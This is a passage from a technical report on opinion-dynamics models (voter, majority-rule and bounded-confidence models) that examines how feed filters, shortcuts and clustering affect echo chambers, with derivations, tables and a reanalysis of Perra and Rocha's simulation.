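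This filter is milder than the preference filter because the chance of switching falls to zero only if b = 1 or nobody disagrees. It still favours the majority. If 20% of a well-mixed population holds A and 80% holds B, with b = 0.5, a B holder perceives 11% support for A and an A holder perceives 67% support for B. When everyone copies in proportion to the support they perceive, 8.9% of the population moves from B to A and 13.3% moves from A to B. Without the filter, both flows would be 16%. The filter slows both flows, but it slows the flow into the minority more, so the minority shrinks.

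If copying were all that happened, the minority would shrink to nothing. Peralta and colleagues also let people change their minds independently of their friends, which they call noise. In their version of proportional copying, the noisy voter model, the chance of switching is

η + (1 − 2η) × (perceived opposing share),

where η, the noise level, is between 0 and 0.5. (They write Q for it, which stands for timeline length here.) Even a person who sees no opposition at all switches with probability η.

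In a large population without a filter, any amount of noise leads to an even split in the long run. With a filter, one opinion can keep a lasting majority as long as the noise stays below a critical level η_c, given by

η_c / (1 − 2η_c) = b(1 − b) / (2 − b)².

The right-hand side is largest at b = 2/3, where it equals 1/8 and the critical noise is 10%. Up to that point, stronger filtering makes a lasting majority possible at higher noise levels. In this sense the filter promotes consensus, though "consensus" here covers any stable majority, even one short of full agreement. For b = 0.5 and 5% noise, for example, the rate equation gives a split of 86 to 14. Beyond b = 2/3, the filter hides so many opponents that people hardly copy each other any more, and independent changes of mind push the population back towards an even split.

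### People who follow the majority

The same filter has the opposite effect on people who follow the majority of the friends they can see. In the majority-vote model, a person adopts the visible majority's opinion with probability 1 − η and the other with probability η. To convert someone, opponents must now make up more than half of the person's visible friends, which by the formula above means more than 1/(2 − b) of all their friends, or two thirds when b = 0.5.

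Suppose the noise is 5% and the population starts at 60 to 40. Without a filter, members of the minority see that 60% of their friends disagree with them, most of them switch, and the population ends at 95 to 5. With b = 0.5, they perceive only 43% opposition, so people on both sides think they are in the majority. Only noise then changes anyone's mind, and because it affects the larger group more often, the population drifts to 50-50 and stays there. A population that starts at 80 to 20 still ends at 95 to 5, because 80% is above the two-thirds mark. Peralta and colleagues find that, for people with very many friends, a majority lasts only if noise is below (1 − b)/(2 − b). This threshold falls from 50% without a filter to 33% at b = 0.5 and 17% at b = 0.8, so the filter promotes coexistence here.

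In a model between these cases, a person switches only if α randomly chosen friends all disagree with them. With α = 1, this is ordinary copying. As α rises, the filtering strength that most favours a lasting majority falls, following (2/3)(2 − α), and reaches zero at α = 2. So requiring two disagreeing friends instead of one is about enough to reverse the effect of the filter.

We should therefore be careful with general statements about what personalisation does to opinion. Users in Perra and Rocha's simulation copy opinions in proportion to what they see, and the majority grows at least as much because of that assumption as because of the feed. Network structure plays no part in the reversal either, because the equations don't depend on the distribution of degrees when people have very many friends and respond only to the share who disagree.

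### Feeds based on past opinions

Peralta and colleagues' filter uses only a person's present opinion, so somebody who switches immediately gets the other side's view of the world. A feed that follows a user's history makes switching back more likely. De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, study such a feed in a population where anyone can copy anyone. At each update, a person copies a random other person with probability 1 − λ and a personal information source with probability λ. The source supports A with probability

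cⁿ / (1 + cⁿ),

where n is the number of past updates that left the person with A, minus the number that left them with B. The constant c sets how fast the source adapts. For c = 1.01, a lead of 100 updates for A makes the source support A 73% of the time, and a lead of 500 makes it 99%.

In simulations with 500 people, a little personalisation made the population reach unanimity sooner than in the plain voter model. With more personalisation, some runs did not reach unanimity, and with a lot, none did. The outcome depends on whether one opinion gets ahead by chance before people's histories diverge. If it does, all the personal sources come to favour that opinion and pull everyone towards it. If not, some sources support A and others B, and each person keeps the opinion their source supports.

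Whether a population reaches unanimity depends on its size, because chance gives one side a smaller lead in a large population. De Marzo and colleagues derive a size below which unanimity is certain when λ is under one half. For c = 1.01, their formula gives about 330,000 people at λ = 0.2, 2,500 at λ = 0.3 and 120 at λ = 0.4. The true limit may be higher, but the steep fall shows that a little extra personalisation can be enough to prevent unanimity. *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (2022) extends the analysis to more than two opinions and finds that any personalisation prevents unanimity in the limit of an infinite population.

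This helps to explain why the minority survives in Perra and Rocha's model but vanishes under simple hiding without noise. Their preference filter uses only the current opinion, but the carried-over timeline works as a memory.

### Opinions on a scale

All the models so far allow only two opinions, or a few. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) instead represents each person's opinion as a number between 0 and 1. When two people meet, both move to the midpoint of their opinions if those opinions differ by no more than a tolerance ε. Otherwise, neither opinion changes. Models with such a limit are called bounded-confidence models.

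The filter determines who meets whom. Once the model has picked person i at random, it picks j as the partner with probability

pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σₖ dᵢₖ^(−γ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two opinions, the sum runs over everyone except i, and γ is the strength of the algorithmic bias. With γ = 0, all partners are equally likely. If there are two candidates, at distances 0.1 and 0.4, the closer one has an 80% chance at γ = 1 and a 94% chance at γ = 2. Nobody becomes entirely invisible, unlike in a full timeline under the preference filter.

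Sîrbu and colleagues ran the model with 500 people, 100 times for each setting, and counted the groups that remained. Their count gives large groups more weight, so two equal halves count as 2 and a split of 400 to 100 counts as about 1.5. At ε = 0.35, the population formed one group without bias, and further groups began to appear at γ = 1.3. At ε = 0.32, there were nearly two groups at γ = 1.6. At ε = 0.2, where two groups form even without bias, the bias raised the number towards three. The bias also increased the average distance between opinions. When people were more tolerant, with ε above 0.4, they always formed one group, even with a strong bias.

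Very small groups barely affect the count, so a count of one does not mean that everyone agrees. According to Starnini and colleagues, an infinite, unfiltered population whose opinions start out evenly spread reaches complete consensus once the tolerance ε exceeds 0.5.

The filter's largest effect was on how long opinions took to settle. For ε = 0.4, the curve that Sîrbu and colleagues plot alongside their measured times rises more than a hundredfold between γ = 0 and γ = 1.6, although the population ends in one group either way. Each meeting reduces disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two people, and under the filter most meetings are between people who nearly agree already, so they change little. Even with no tolerance limit, several groups can exist side by side for a long time before they merge, and a population observed during that time would look fragmented.

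Small populations split more easily in this model, the reverse of what De Marzo and colleagues found. With few people, the initial opinions leave gaps that groups can form around, whereas in the two-opinion model chance easily carries a small population to one side. Consensus was also harder to reach when Sîrbu and colleagues deliberately put a gap in the initial opinions. They caution that groups in their model never change once formed, and that they left out random changes of opinion, which can help groups merge.

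The slowdown does not occur with every filter either. In *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities*, Thompsky, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the chance that two people meet rise after they compromise and fall after they ignore each other. They prove that the weight of a link eventually approaches its maximum if the two people it connects settle on the same opinion, and zero if they do not. For small tolerances, this adaptation sped up convergence on dense networks and slowed it down on sparse ones. The speed-up probably occurs because people have fewer meetings with partners they would ignore, whereas Sîrbu and colleagues' filter steers them towards partners whose opinions are already close to theirs.

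### Why a filter alone cannot create domains

Even when everyone is linked to everyone else, a filter can thus enlarge a majority, lock people into their opinions or keep groups apart on an opinion scale. But it cannot produce an echo chamber in the sense of a compact domain, because in such a population all people have practically the same neighbours, whatever they believe. In the noisy voter model's split of 86 to 14, about 24% of all links join an A to a B. This is exactly the interface density that random placement would give, and no filter can lower it without changing the split. A domain can form only where people have different neighbours, and its size then depends on how many links separate one neighbourhood from another.

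## Path length: why shortcuts stop like-minded regions from growing

Like-minded regions grow even in the plain voter model, where people copy random friends and there is no feed. On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, each change of mind moves the border between two regions by one place. When two borders meet, they disappear along with the region between them. New borders cannot appear, because nobody inside a region has a dissenting neighbour to copy. The number of borders can therefore only fall, so the average region grows.

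A border that moves at random takes four times as long to get twice as far, so after t updates per person, domain size grows as √t and the interface density falls as 1/√t. On a long ring where each person has two neighbours and opinions start as a random 50-50 mix, the density is about 1/(2√(πt)). It is about 0.04 after 50 updates per person, when domains average 25 people, and 0.02 after 200, when they average 50.

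Borders between like-minded regions are long, ragged lines on a grid and hard to define in a random network. It is easier to follow the opinions themselves.

### Tracing an opinion back to its source

In the voter model, people only copy their friends' opinions, so every opinion traces back to someone who held it at the start. You got your current opinion from the friend you last copied, who got it from the friend they had last copied at that point, and so on. Followed backwards in time, this chain is a random walk from friend to friend. Vazquez and Eguíluz (2008), in *Analytical Solution of the Voter Model on Disordered Networks*, note that this correspondence with merging random walks helps to solve many features of the model.

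If the chains of two friends meet, they merge, and the friends have the same opinion because it has the same source. If the chains have not met by the time they reach the start, they lead to two different people, who disagree half the time when opinion splits evenly at random. So

ρ = ½ × (probability that the chains of two linked people have not met).

Two chains always meet eventually on a ring, but they usually don't in a large random network where everyone has six friends. Short loops are rare in such a network, so the links around any person branch like a tree. The chains of two friends start one link apart. At each step one chain moves to a random friend, and only one of the six moves leads towards the other chain. The distance shrinks with probability 1/6 and grows with probability 5/6, so the chance that it ever reaches zero is (1/6)/(5/6) = 1/5. The other four-fifths of pairs never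 share a source, and half of those pairs disagree, which gives ρ = 0.4. The density falls from 0.5 to 0.4 within a few updates and then stays at that level, which physicists call a plateau.

Vazquez and Eguíluz get the same value in a different way. Their formula for an even split is (μ − 2)/(2(μ − 1)), where μ is the mean degree. It does not depend on the spread of the degrees, so the configuration model, with a mean degree of 5.5, should level off at about 0.39.

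The flat grid is the borderline case, where two chains always meet eventually but can take extremely long to do so. Frachebourg and Krapivsky, in *Exact Results for Kinetics of Catalytic Reactions*, solved the voter model for lattices of every dimension and found that the density on a two-dimensional grid falls as one over the logarithm of time. In three or more dimensions it levels off above zero, as it does in a random network. The decay on the grid is so slow that earlier simulations could not identify its form. One set of data fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.096 about as well as a logarithm raised to the power 0.59. According to *Percolation and coarsening in the bidimensional voter model* (2015), several later studies also settled on a logarithm with an exponent of about 0.6, although the true exponent is 1.

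The chain argument gives these interface densities for very large populations without any filter, starting from 0.5:

| Network | After 10 updates per person | After 50 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, six links each | 0.18 | 0.085 | 0.019 |
| Grid | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Ring, every link rewired | about 0.40 | about 0.40 | about 0.40 |
| Configuration model | about 0.39 | about 0.39 | about 0.39 |

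(For the grid, Frachebourg and Krapivsky's late-time formula, π/(2 ln t + ln 256), gives a slightly higher 0.23 after 50 updates.)

The networks in this table fall in the same order as in Perra and Rocha's simulation, where domains were strong on the clustered rings, weaker on the grid and almost absent on the other two networks. The theory produces this order without timelines or feed rules, so much of what looks like an interaction between algorithm and network probably results from copying alone.

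### Dimensions between one and infinity

Physicists summarise these results with a network's effective dimension. Domains keep growing if it is two or less and stop growing if it is more. San Miguel, Eguíluz and colleagues explain in *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* why domains stop growing in small worlds. The average path length of a small world grows only with the logarithm of the population, more slowly than in a lattice of any finite dimension, so its effective dimension is infinite. Hubs do not change this classification, since domains in a network with hubs but long paths keep growing, as they do in a ring.

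The dimension does not have to be a whole number. *Ageing in the exact correlations of the voter model on a fractal* (2026) derives a decay of t^−(1 − d_s/2) on fractals, where d_s, the spectral dimension, reflects how readily a random walk returns to its starting point. For the Sierpinski triangle, a triangle with ever smaller triangular holes, this formula predicts an exponent of 0.317, while an earlier simulation found 0.346.

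In *Exact solution of the long-range voter model in arbitrary dimensions*, Rippa, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) let everyone on a lattice of dimension d copy anyone else, with a probability that falls with distance r as r^−(d + σ). The effective dimension is 2d/β, where β is the smaller of σ and 2. On a ring (d = 1) with σ = 1.5, the effective dimension is 1.33, and regions of similar opinion grow as t^(2/3), faster than the t^(1/2) growth seen when people copy only their neighbours. With σ = 0.5, the effective dimension is 4, and the regions stop growing.

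Distant contacts can even make like-minded regions grow faster, provided that contacts become rare quickly enough as distance increases. The shortcuts in a Watts-Strogatz network don't become rarer with distance, because each rewired end is equally likely to land anywhere on the ring.

### Even rare shortcuts create a plateau

In a 2003 study of small worlds, Castellano and colleagues simulated the voter model on rings of 200 to 3,200 people with four neighbours each and 5% of links rewired. At first the interface density fell as on an ordinary ring. It then levelled off for a time proportional to the population (fitted exponent 1.02) before the runs ended in full agreement. Adding random links to the ring instead of rewiring existing ones had the same effect.

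To see how the plateau depends on the rewiring probability p (called g in the main simulation), they used networks of 100,000 people and values of p from 0.0002 to 0.005. The height of the plateau was proportional to p, and the time to reach it was proportional to 1/p². When they divided each density by p and multiplied time by p², the five curves coincided.

Both results follow from comparing the length of a domain with the typical distance between shortcuts along the ring, which is proportional to 1/p. While domains are much shorter than this distance, most borders never come near a shortcut, and domain length grows as √t, as usual. Growth stops once a domain is about as long as the distance between shortcuts, which takes a time proportional to 1/p². Halving the number of shortcuts therefore doubles the final domain size and quadruples the time needed to reach it.

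Castellano and colleagues describe the shortcuts as obstacles that tend to pin the borders in place. A shortcut also lets opinions change inside a domain, where otherwise nothing happens. Suppose someone deep inside a B domain has five B neighbours and a shortcut to a person who holds A. She copies A one time in six, and her neighbours may then copy her. Most of these small A patches die out, but the shortcut keeps creating new ones.

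The proportionality to p seems to hold only when p is very small. Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel reached this conclusion in *Voter model dynamics in complex networks* after simulating 10,000 people with eight links each and values of p up to 0.1. In their simulations too, more rewiring led to smaller domains.

When p is small, regions of similar opinion stay much smaller if the shortcuts keep changing than if they are permanent. Vilone and Castellano, in *Solution of voter model dynamics on annealed small-world networks*, solved a version in which the distant contact is a new random person each time. The typical length of a region is then proportional to 1/√p, rather than 1/p as with permanent shortcuts. Ignoring constant factors, p = 0.0001 gives a length of 100 with changing contacts and 10,000 with permanent ones. A region's border has to wander to a permanent shortcut before the shortcut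 can affect it, which takes a time of order 1/p². A changing contact can reach the border anywhere, so this takes only a time of order 1/p. By the same logic, a feed that occasionally shows posts by random strangers should break up these regions more effectively than one that shows an equal share of posts from a few fixed, distant friends.

### More disagreement, but earlier unanimity

In the runs with up to 3,200 people, the small-world network had more disagreement than the ordinary ring most of the time, yet it reached full agreement sooner. Both are possible because full agreement is the last stage of domain growth on the ring but not in the small world.

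If everyone has the same degree and updates once per round, about Nρ of the N people change their minds in a round, and each is as likely to switch to A as to B. The number of A holders therefore rises or falls by one, at random, about Nρ times per round. Starting from N/2, it has to move by N/2 to reach zero or N, which takes roughly (N/2)² changes, or N/(4ρ) rounds.

With a plateau at 0.4, one opinion would disappear after about 0.6N rounds. Vazquez and Eguíluz's formula gives 0.87N, because disagreement declines as one opinion gains ground. For 100,000 people, that is 87,000 updates per person. On the unrewired ring with six links per person, ρ keeps falling, so people change their minds less and less often, and the number holding each opinion shifts more slowly. The time needed then grows as N², reaching on the order of 200 million updates per person for 100,000 people. Shortcuts preserve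 disagreement, so the number holding each opinion fluctuates more, and eventually a fluctuation eliminates one of them.

Averages over many runs can hide this by making ordering look rapid. Castellano, Loreto and colleagues, in *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*, found that the average interface density on random networks falls exponentially because more and more runs have ended in unanimity and count as zero. In the runs still going, the density stays high. Vazquez and Eguíluz put it at (μ − 2)/(3(μ − 1)), where μ is the average number of links per node, or 0.27 with six links each.

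They also found that the population in such a run consists of two giant domains, where a domain is any connected set of people with the same opinion. Nearly all A holders can reach each other through other A holders, and the same is true of B holders. At a density of 0.4, however, the average person disagrees with 2.4 of their six friends. Each domain may contain almost half the population, but the two are interwoven, so they are not echo chambers in the sense of compact domains.

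### Domain borders under the majority rule

In zero-temperature Glauber dynamics, people follow the majority of their friends without any noise. On a grid, an A holder with three A neighbours and one B neighbour never switches, whereas someone who copies a random neighbour, as in the voter model, would switch one time in four. An A holder who sticks out into B territory, with three B neighbours, always switches. Straight borders are therefore stable, and bumps disappear. The borders behave as if under tension, like the surface of a soap bubble, and small domains shrink because their borders curve inwards. Borders in the voter model have no such tension and only move at random.

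Tension makes domains on a grid grow much faster, and the interface density falls as a power of time rather than logarithmically. But tension can also leave a population stuck. According to the comparison by Castellano and colleagues, about a third of large populations on a flat grid never reach full agreement under the majority rule. On random networks, some runs ended with two interwoven domains of roughly equal size. A few people kept switching back and forth, but the number of disagreeing links stopped falling. Finite populations of copiers on the same networks always reached full agreement eventually, because their random choices allow large fluctuations that cannot happen under the majority rule.

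Under the majority rule, shortcuts can stop borders completely. Suppose everyone on a ring has two neighbours, and one person also has a link to a distant friend who holds A. When a border reaches this person, one neighbour holds A and the other holds B, so the distant friend's opinion settles the majority. The person keeps A for as long as the friend does, and the border cannot pass. Under copying, the same person would adopt B one time in three. *Interface Motion and Pinning in Small World Networks* reports that domains under the majority rule stop growing at a size that shrinks as shortcuts become more common, roughly as if growth on an ordinary ring had ended at time 1/p². Copying gives the same dependence on p, but people in the voter model keep changing their minds during the plateau, whereas borders under the majority rule stop moving.

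The preference filter makes Perra and Rocha's users behave somewhat more as they would under the majority rule. They keep their opinion when they agree with those around them, but still switch often when they disagree. This may be why the filter produced stronger domains than the random feed when timelines had 20 posts, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### Had the shortcuts acted by step 500?

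Perra and Rocha report that strong polarisation emerged on the clustered rings "independently of the average path length". The theory of shortcuts predicts that these rings will differ, but only after some time. By step 500, a user had updated about 50 times on average. The scaling laws leave out numerical factors needed to judge whether this was long enough, so this report's own estimate, below, includes them.

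On a ring where each person has six links, the average domain in the plain voter model is about 7.7√t people long. (The length is √(2πvt), where v = 28/3 is the rate at which the squared distance between two chains grows.) After 50 updates, this is 54 people. The distance between shortcuts is less clear. Castellano and colleagues use 2/(kp), where k is the number of neighbours on one side. For k = 3 and p = 0.01, this gives 67 people. Counting both ends of every shortcut instead gives one end for every 17 people. Domains reach 17 people after about 5 updates and 67 people after about 76. Fifty updates falls between these two times, so comparing the lengths does not settle the question.

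A better answer comes from the chains, in which each step follows a rewired link with probability 0.01. A chain of 50 steps uses half a shortcut on average, and at most 39% of such chains use any (1 − 0.99^50). To get an upper limit on the effect, suppose that every step has the same 1% chance of using a shortcut and that two chains never meet once either has used one. The interface density after 50 updates is then 0.13 with shortcuts and 0.085 without. That would be a noticeable difference, although both values are far below the 0.40 of the fully rewired ring. The true effect should be smaller, because shortcuts are permanent and a chain can return along the one it took.

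But timelines in Perra and Rocha's model contain old posts, so 50 updates amount to fewer than 50 steps of a chain. A user of average activity with six such friends receives about six new posts between visits. Under the random rule, 20 of the resulting 26 posts stay, and the average post in the timeline is about 40 time steps old. Its author chose the opinion about 10 time steps before posting it. Each chain step therefore goes back about 50 time steps, and a run of 500 time steps contains around 10 chain steps. Under the newest-first rule, the average post is about 17 time steps old, so the same run contains nearly 20.

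| Chain steps | Ring without shortcuts | Ring with 1% rewired, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (random feed, step 500) | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 20 (newest-first feed, step 500) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 50 (plain voter model, 50 updates) | 0.085 | 0.13 |

So at step 500 shortcuts would have raised the interface density by less than a tenth under the random feed and by about a fifth at most under the newest-first feed. Unequal activity makes these estimates rougher, but two rings that differ this little could easily look alike in a plot of friends' opinions. The theory predicts the similarity that Perra and Rocha found at such an early step, so it is only weak evidence that path length doesn't matter.

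### What a longer run would show

If the simulation continued, the four feed rules should behave differently. Under the random and newest-first rules, users keep copying fresh opinions, so the interface densities of the two clustered rings should gradually diverge. After 1,000 chain steps, the density on the unrewired ring would be about 0.02, with domains of about 240 people. On the ring with 1% rewiring, it should have levelled off between 0.07 and 0.13. The lower value assumes that domains stop growing at 67 people, and the upper one comes from the calculation with chains that never meet again. Reaching 1,000 chain steps would take roughly 50,000 time steps with the random feed and 27,000 with the newest-first feed.

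Under the preference filter, the rings should stay similar to one another no matter how long the simulation runs, because a typical user freezes after roughly 100 steps, long before most chains have crossed a shortcut. The oldest-first rule has a similar effect, because once a timeline is full, nothing new reaches the user through shortcuts or from adjacent users.

Path length may therefore matter least under a preference filter, the rule that people worry about most. If the filter locks in opinions early, it preserves small domains that shortcuts would otherwise have had time to break up. It also stops domains on a ring without shortcuts from slowly growing much larger. Perra and Rocha's longer runs cannot settle this because they track only the population-wide shares of the two opinions. A direct test would be to plot the interface density over time for both clustered rings under the random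 feed.

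## Clustering: how friends who know each other reinforce one opinion

By step 500, both clustered rings had strong domains and the fully rewired ring had almost none. The usual explanation is that friends who know each other reinforce one opinion. They influence each other, so they tend to post similar opinions. Someone who follows several of them sees the same opinion repeatedly, even if it started with one person. A preference filter then hides the few posts that still express a different opinion.

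This argument works well for the ring, but it overstates the importance of triangles. Friends can also influence each other through other people they both know, which is how domains can form on the grid, where clustering is zero.

### Why a neighbourhood on the ring changes slowly

Suppose Ana holds opinion A and lives on a ring where each person has six links. Everyone to her left also holds A and everyone to her right holds B, so she has three A friends and three B friends. Zoe also holds A and has three friends of each kind, but she lives in a random network. Under plain copying, each has a 50% chance of switching.

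Ana's three A friends have four, five and six A friends, so they switch with probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 0, respectively. Her three B friends switch with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If each friend updates once from this starting point, an average of 1.5 of the six switch.

Zoe's friends don't know each other. Apart from Zoe, each has five friends, who are as likely to hold A as B. Her A friends therefore switch with probability 2.5/6 and her B friends with probability 3.5/6, so three of her friends switch on average. Zoe's friends change opinion twice as fast as Ana's, although both women see the same mix of opinions today.

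### One opinion, several posts

Agreement among friends in a clustered network is far from independent. After 50 updates per person without a filter, the opinions of two friends of the same person traced back to the same original holder about 80% of the time on the unrewired ring, compared with 4% in a random network with six links each. If Ana, on the ring, sees two friends post A, she is usually seeing two copies of one opinion, while Zoe, in the random network, is usually seeing two separate opinions. The users in these models can't tell the difference and give every post the same weight.

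On the grid, the figure is about 45%, even though the grid has no triangles. Your neighbour above and your neighbour to the right are not linked, but both know the person diagonally between them, so opinions can travel through that person as well as through you. Longer loops like this one can bring the same opinion back to you, just as triangles do.

### What the preference filter adds

To compare the feeds, suppose that a user's 20-post timeline already reflects their six friends in proportion, and that each friend has written one new post since the last visit. The chance of switching is then:

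| Friends who agree | Random feed | Preference filter | Where such users live on the ring | Share of users in a random network, 50-50 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 35% | at the border | 31% |
| 4 of 6 | 33% | 13% | second from the border | 23% |
| 5 of 6 | 17% | 0% | third from the border | 9% |
| 6 of 6 | 0% | 0% | further inside | 2% |

(The remaining 34% of users in the random network have two agreeing friends or fewer.)

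On the ring, the filter protects everyone from the third place inwards against conversion. In the random network, only 11% of users have the five or six agreeing friends they need for that protection. The filter still reduces the share of users there who switch in a round from 50% to 36%, but it doesn't sort them into regions.

The filter also helps a domain absorb dissenters. A lone B holder deep inside an A domain, whose timeline contains only her friends' A posts, will switch at her next visit under either feed. Under the random feed, each of her six friends has a 17% chance of copying her before she switches, so she converts one friend on average, compared with none under the preference filter.

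### Many triangles and short paths

Rewiring the ring scatters people's contacts as well as removing triangles, so a fair test of clustering would add triangles while keeping everyone's number of links the same and the paths short. One way is to put people into small groups in which everybody knows everybody, and let the groups overlap at random. If each person belongs to three groups of three, they have six friends, and three of the 15 possible pairs of those friends are linked, so the clustering is 0.2.

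The plain voter model can be solved on such a network with the chains from the previous section. When two chains are one link apart, one of the six possible moves leads to the other chain, one leads to the third member of the same group and keeps the distance unchanged, and four lead away. The chains therefore meet with probability 1/4, compared with 1/5 without triangles, and the interface density levels off at ½ × 3/4 = 0.375 instead of 0.40.

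Larger groups give higher clustering:

| Each person's six links | Clustering | Interface density at the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| six separate friends | 0 | 0.40 |
| three groups of three | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| two groups of four | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| one group of six and one outside friend | 0.67 | 0.22 |

None of these 100,000-person networks has an average path much longer than a dozen steps. Triangles clearly reduce disagreement, but even with a clustering of 0.67, the density of disagreement is still 0.22. On the unrewired ring, where clustering is lower at 0.6, the density falls below 0.22 within ten updates per person and keeps falling. On the grid, which has no triangles, it reaches that level after about 30 updates per person.

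Under plain copying, clustering by itself produces agreement within small groups. In the last network of the table, the average person disagrees with one of their five group-mates, and with their outside friend one time in three. Large domains require each group to overlap with the next, as on the ring, so that agreement can spread from neighbour to neighbour. A preference filter might make the small groups more uniform, since five agreeing friends are enough for it to hide the sixth, but it could not join the groups into larger domains.

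### Simulations with more triangles

*Fast but multi-partisan* (Zarei, Gandica and Rocha, 2023) comes close to this test but uses a different opinion rule. In its bounded-confidence model, only linked people interact, and both move to the midpoint between their opinions if these differ by less than the tolerance ε. There is no filter. One family of networks grows person by person, and newcomers prefer to link to people who have many links and who resemble them in some attribute, such as age. Giving similarity more weight raised clustering from 0.03 to 0.18, while paths stayed short. The published betweenness values, which measure how many shortest routes pass through a person, imply average path lengths of 3.5 to 4.6 steps in a population of 1,000.

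For ε below 0.3, the more clustered networks ended with more opinion groups. At 0.3 and above, everyone converged on a single opinion in every network. A Watts-Strogatz network with a clustering of 0.18 also produced additional groups, and Zarei and colleagues conclude from this that triangles are enough to increase diversity. But the similarity-based network with the same clustering produced still more groups, and it had stronger community structure. The hubs also became smaller as similarity gained weight. The triangles probably account for some of the increase, but it is hard to say how much.

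The timing of conversations had a similar effect. People often communicate in bursts, sending many messages in a short period and then none for a long time. At ε = 0.1, very bursty contact led to about nine groups, twice as many as contact at evenly random times. To see why, suppose Ben's opinion is 0.28, Ana's is 0.20 and Cleo's is 0.36. Ben could compromise with either of them. If he talks to Ana first, both move to 0.24, and Cleo is now 0.12 away, too far for a compromise. A burst of contact lets a few friends agree with each other before anyone else can pull them towards a wider compromise, and triangles keep the conversation among the same few people.

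The paper therefore recommends adding triangles on social media, which is unusual, because it regards two large camps as polarisation and many smaller groups as healthy diversity. It cites a median clustering of about 0.04 in online networks and 0.37 offline, and argues that the low online value helps to explain online polarisation. But the offline networks in this comparison have only a few hundred members and may not be typical of how people are connected in a whole country.

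The model also defines groups by opinion alone, so two people who both end up at 0.31 belong to the same group even if they are at opposite ends of the network. A larger number of groups therefore does not necessarily mean more domains, and ten sealed-off groups would be little improvement on two for someone worried about echo chambers. The simulation does show that local contact prevents people from reaching a common opinion, which fits the results for copying.

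Gao and Xu (2022), in *Echo chamber effects based on a novel three-dimensional Deffuant-Weisbuch model*, compared three networks of 150 people with average path lengths between 2.5 and 2.9 and clustering coefficients of 0.05, 0.13 and 0.23. All three split into separate like-minded groups, with practically no links between them after about 500 time steps. People in the model drop friends whose opinions are too far from their own, and an algorithm gives them new friends with similar opinions, so the original network soon disappears. The result shows that initial clustering matters little if people can replace their friends quickly, but it doesn't test the effect of clustering in a network that stays the same.

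### Majority rules and stubborn users

In their review, Starnini and colleagues report that Botte, Ryckebusch and Rocha (2022) found that clustered networks promote echo chambers when people follow a probabilistic majority rule, meaning they usually adopt the more common opinion among those they see. Algorithms that show people matching opinions strengthened the effect. The review also mentions a model in which people exchange arguments for and against an issue, and small-world networks promote polarisation in that model too. These results make it less likely that the pattern in Perra and Rocha's simulation depends on proportional copying. However, they don't separate the effect of triangles from that of the closeness of contacts, since small-world networks have both.

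Stubborn people weakened the echo chambers in Botte and co-workers' model, probably because they preserve disagreement within a domain. If 20% of people never change their opinion, and they are split evenly between A and B and scattered at random, no domain can become completely uniform. In that case, 47% of A holders with six friends have at least one friend who will always hold B (1 − 0.9⁶).

But stubbornness can also have the opposite effect. In *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users*, Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno modelled accounts whose posts the platform promotes, such as verified profiles. These accounts could reduce polarisation when their owners were open to persuasion. With stubborn users in the model, the promoted accounts could make echo chambers worse, and a small number of extremists could move a population from consensus to polarisation. A stubborn user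 with six friends disturbs a domain only locally, but promotion can give that user enough reach to hold a whole camp together.

### Starting with like-minded friends

Some simulations that compare "network types" vary something other than clustering. *The power of social networks and social media's filter bubble* (Chueca Del Cerro, 2024) models 2,500 people in Catalonia whose national identity ranges from solely Spanish (−1) to solely Catalan (+1). Everyone has offline friends in a Watts-Strogatz network, and 2,000 of them also belong to an online network with hubs. In the "random" condition, friends have mixed identities. In the "homophily-based" condition, the model rewires online links until over 90% of ties connect people whose identities differ by at most 0.5. Both conditions use the same basic methods to build the networks, so the comparison is about who is friends with whom.

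The filter in this model acts on news from the media, which people can then pass on to their friends. Chueca Del Cerro measured the final spread of identities with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same identity and 0.5 if half the population is at each extreme.

| Filter | Mixed friends | Like-minded friends |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| On | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The filter raised the Gini coefficient by 0.04 among mixed friends and 0.10 among like-minded ones, so the filter and like-minded friends reinforced each other. When the simulation started from 2011 survey data instead of a normal distribution, the increases were 0.02 and 0.05. Chueca Del Cerro describes the higher values as greater polarisation, but the initial normal distribution already has a Gini coefficient of about 0.22. Even together, the filter and like-minded friends mostly preserved initial differences,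 while in the other conditions people's opinions moved closer together.

In a later model, Chueca Del Cerro (2026, *The echoes from social media*) found that filtered exposure influenced the emergence of echo chambers most in networks where people started with diverse friends. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because a population already in echo chambers has less room to form new ones. The 2026 study also found that echo chambers present at the start did not always last, even with a filtering algorithm.

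### When one contact is not enough

A single friend can change your mind in a model where people simply copy each other. For some decisions, such as joining a risky protest, people may want to see several others go first. In 2007, Damon Centola and Michael Macy called the spread of such behaviour "complex contagion" and argued that the behaviour spreads better through clustered networks than through long-distance ties.

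Suppose people on the ring permanently adopt a new behaviour once two of their six friends have adopted it, and a few adjacent people start. The person next to the adopters has three adopting friends, the next has two, and the third has only one, so the behaviour advances two places per step in each direction and takes about 25,000 steps to reach 100,000 people. Rewiring 1% of the links hardly helps at first, because a shortcut gives the person at its far end only one adopting friend, and fewer than 200 people have two shortcuts. If one adopting friend were enough, these shortcuts would carry the behaviour to nearly everyone within about a hundred steps. When two are needed and every link is rewired, the behaviour usually doesn't spread at all, because the first adopters share almost no friends outside their own group.

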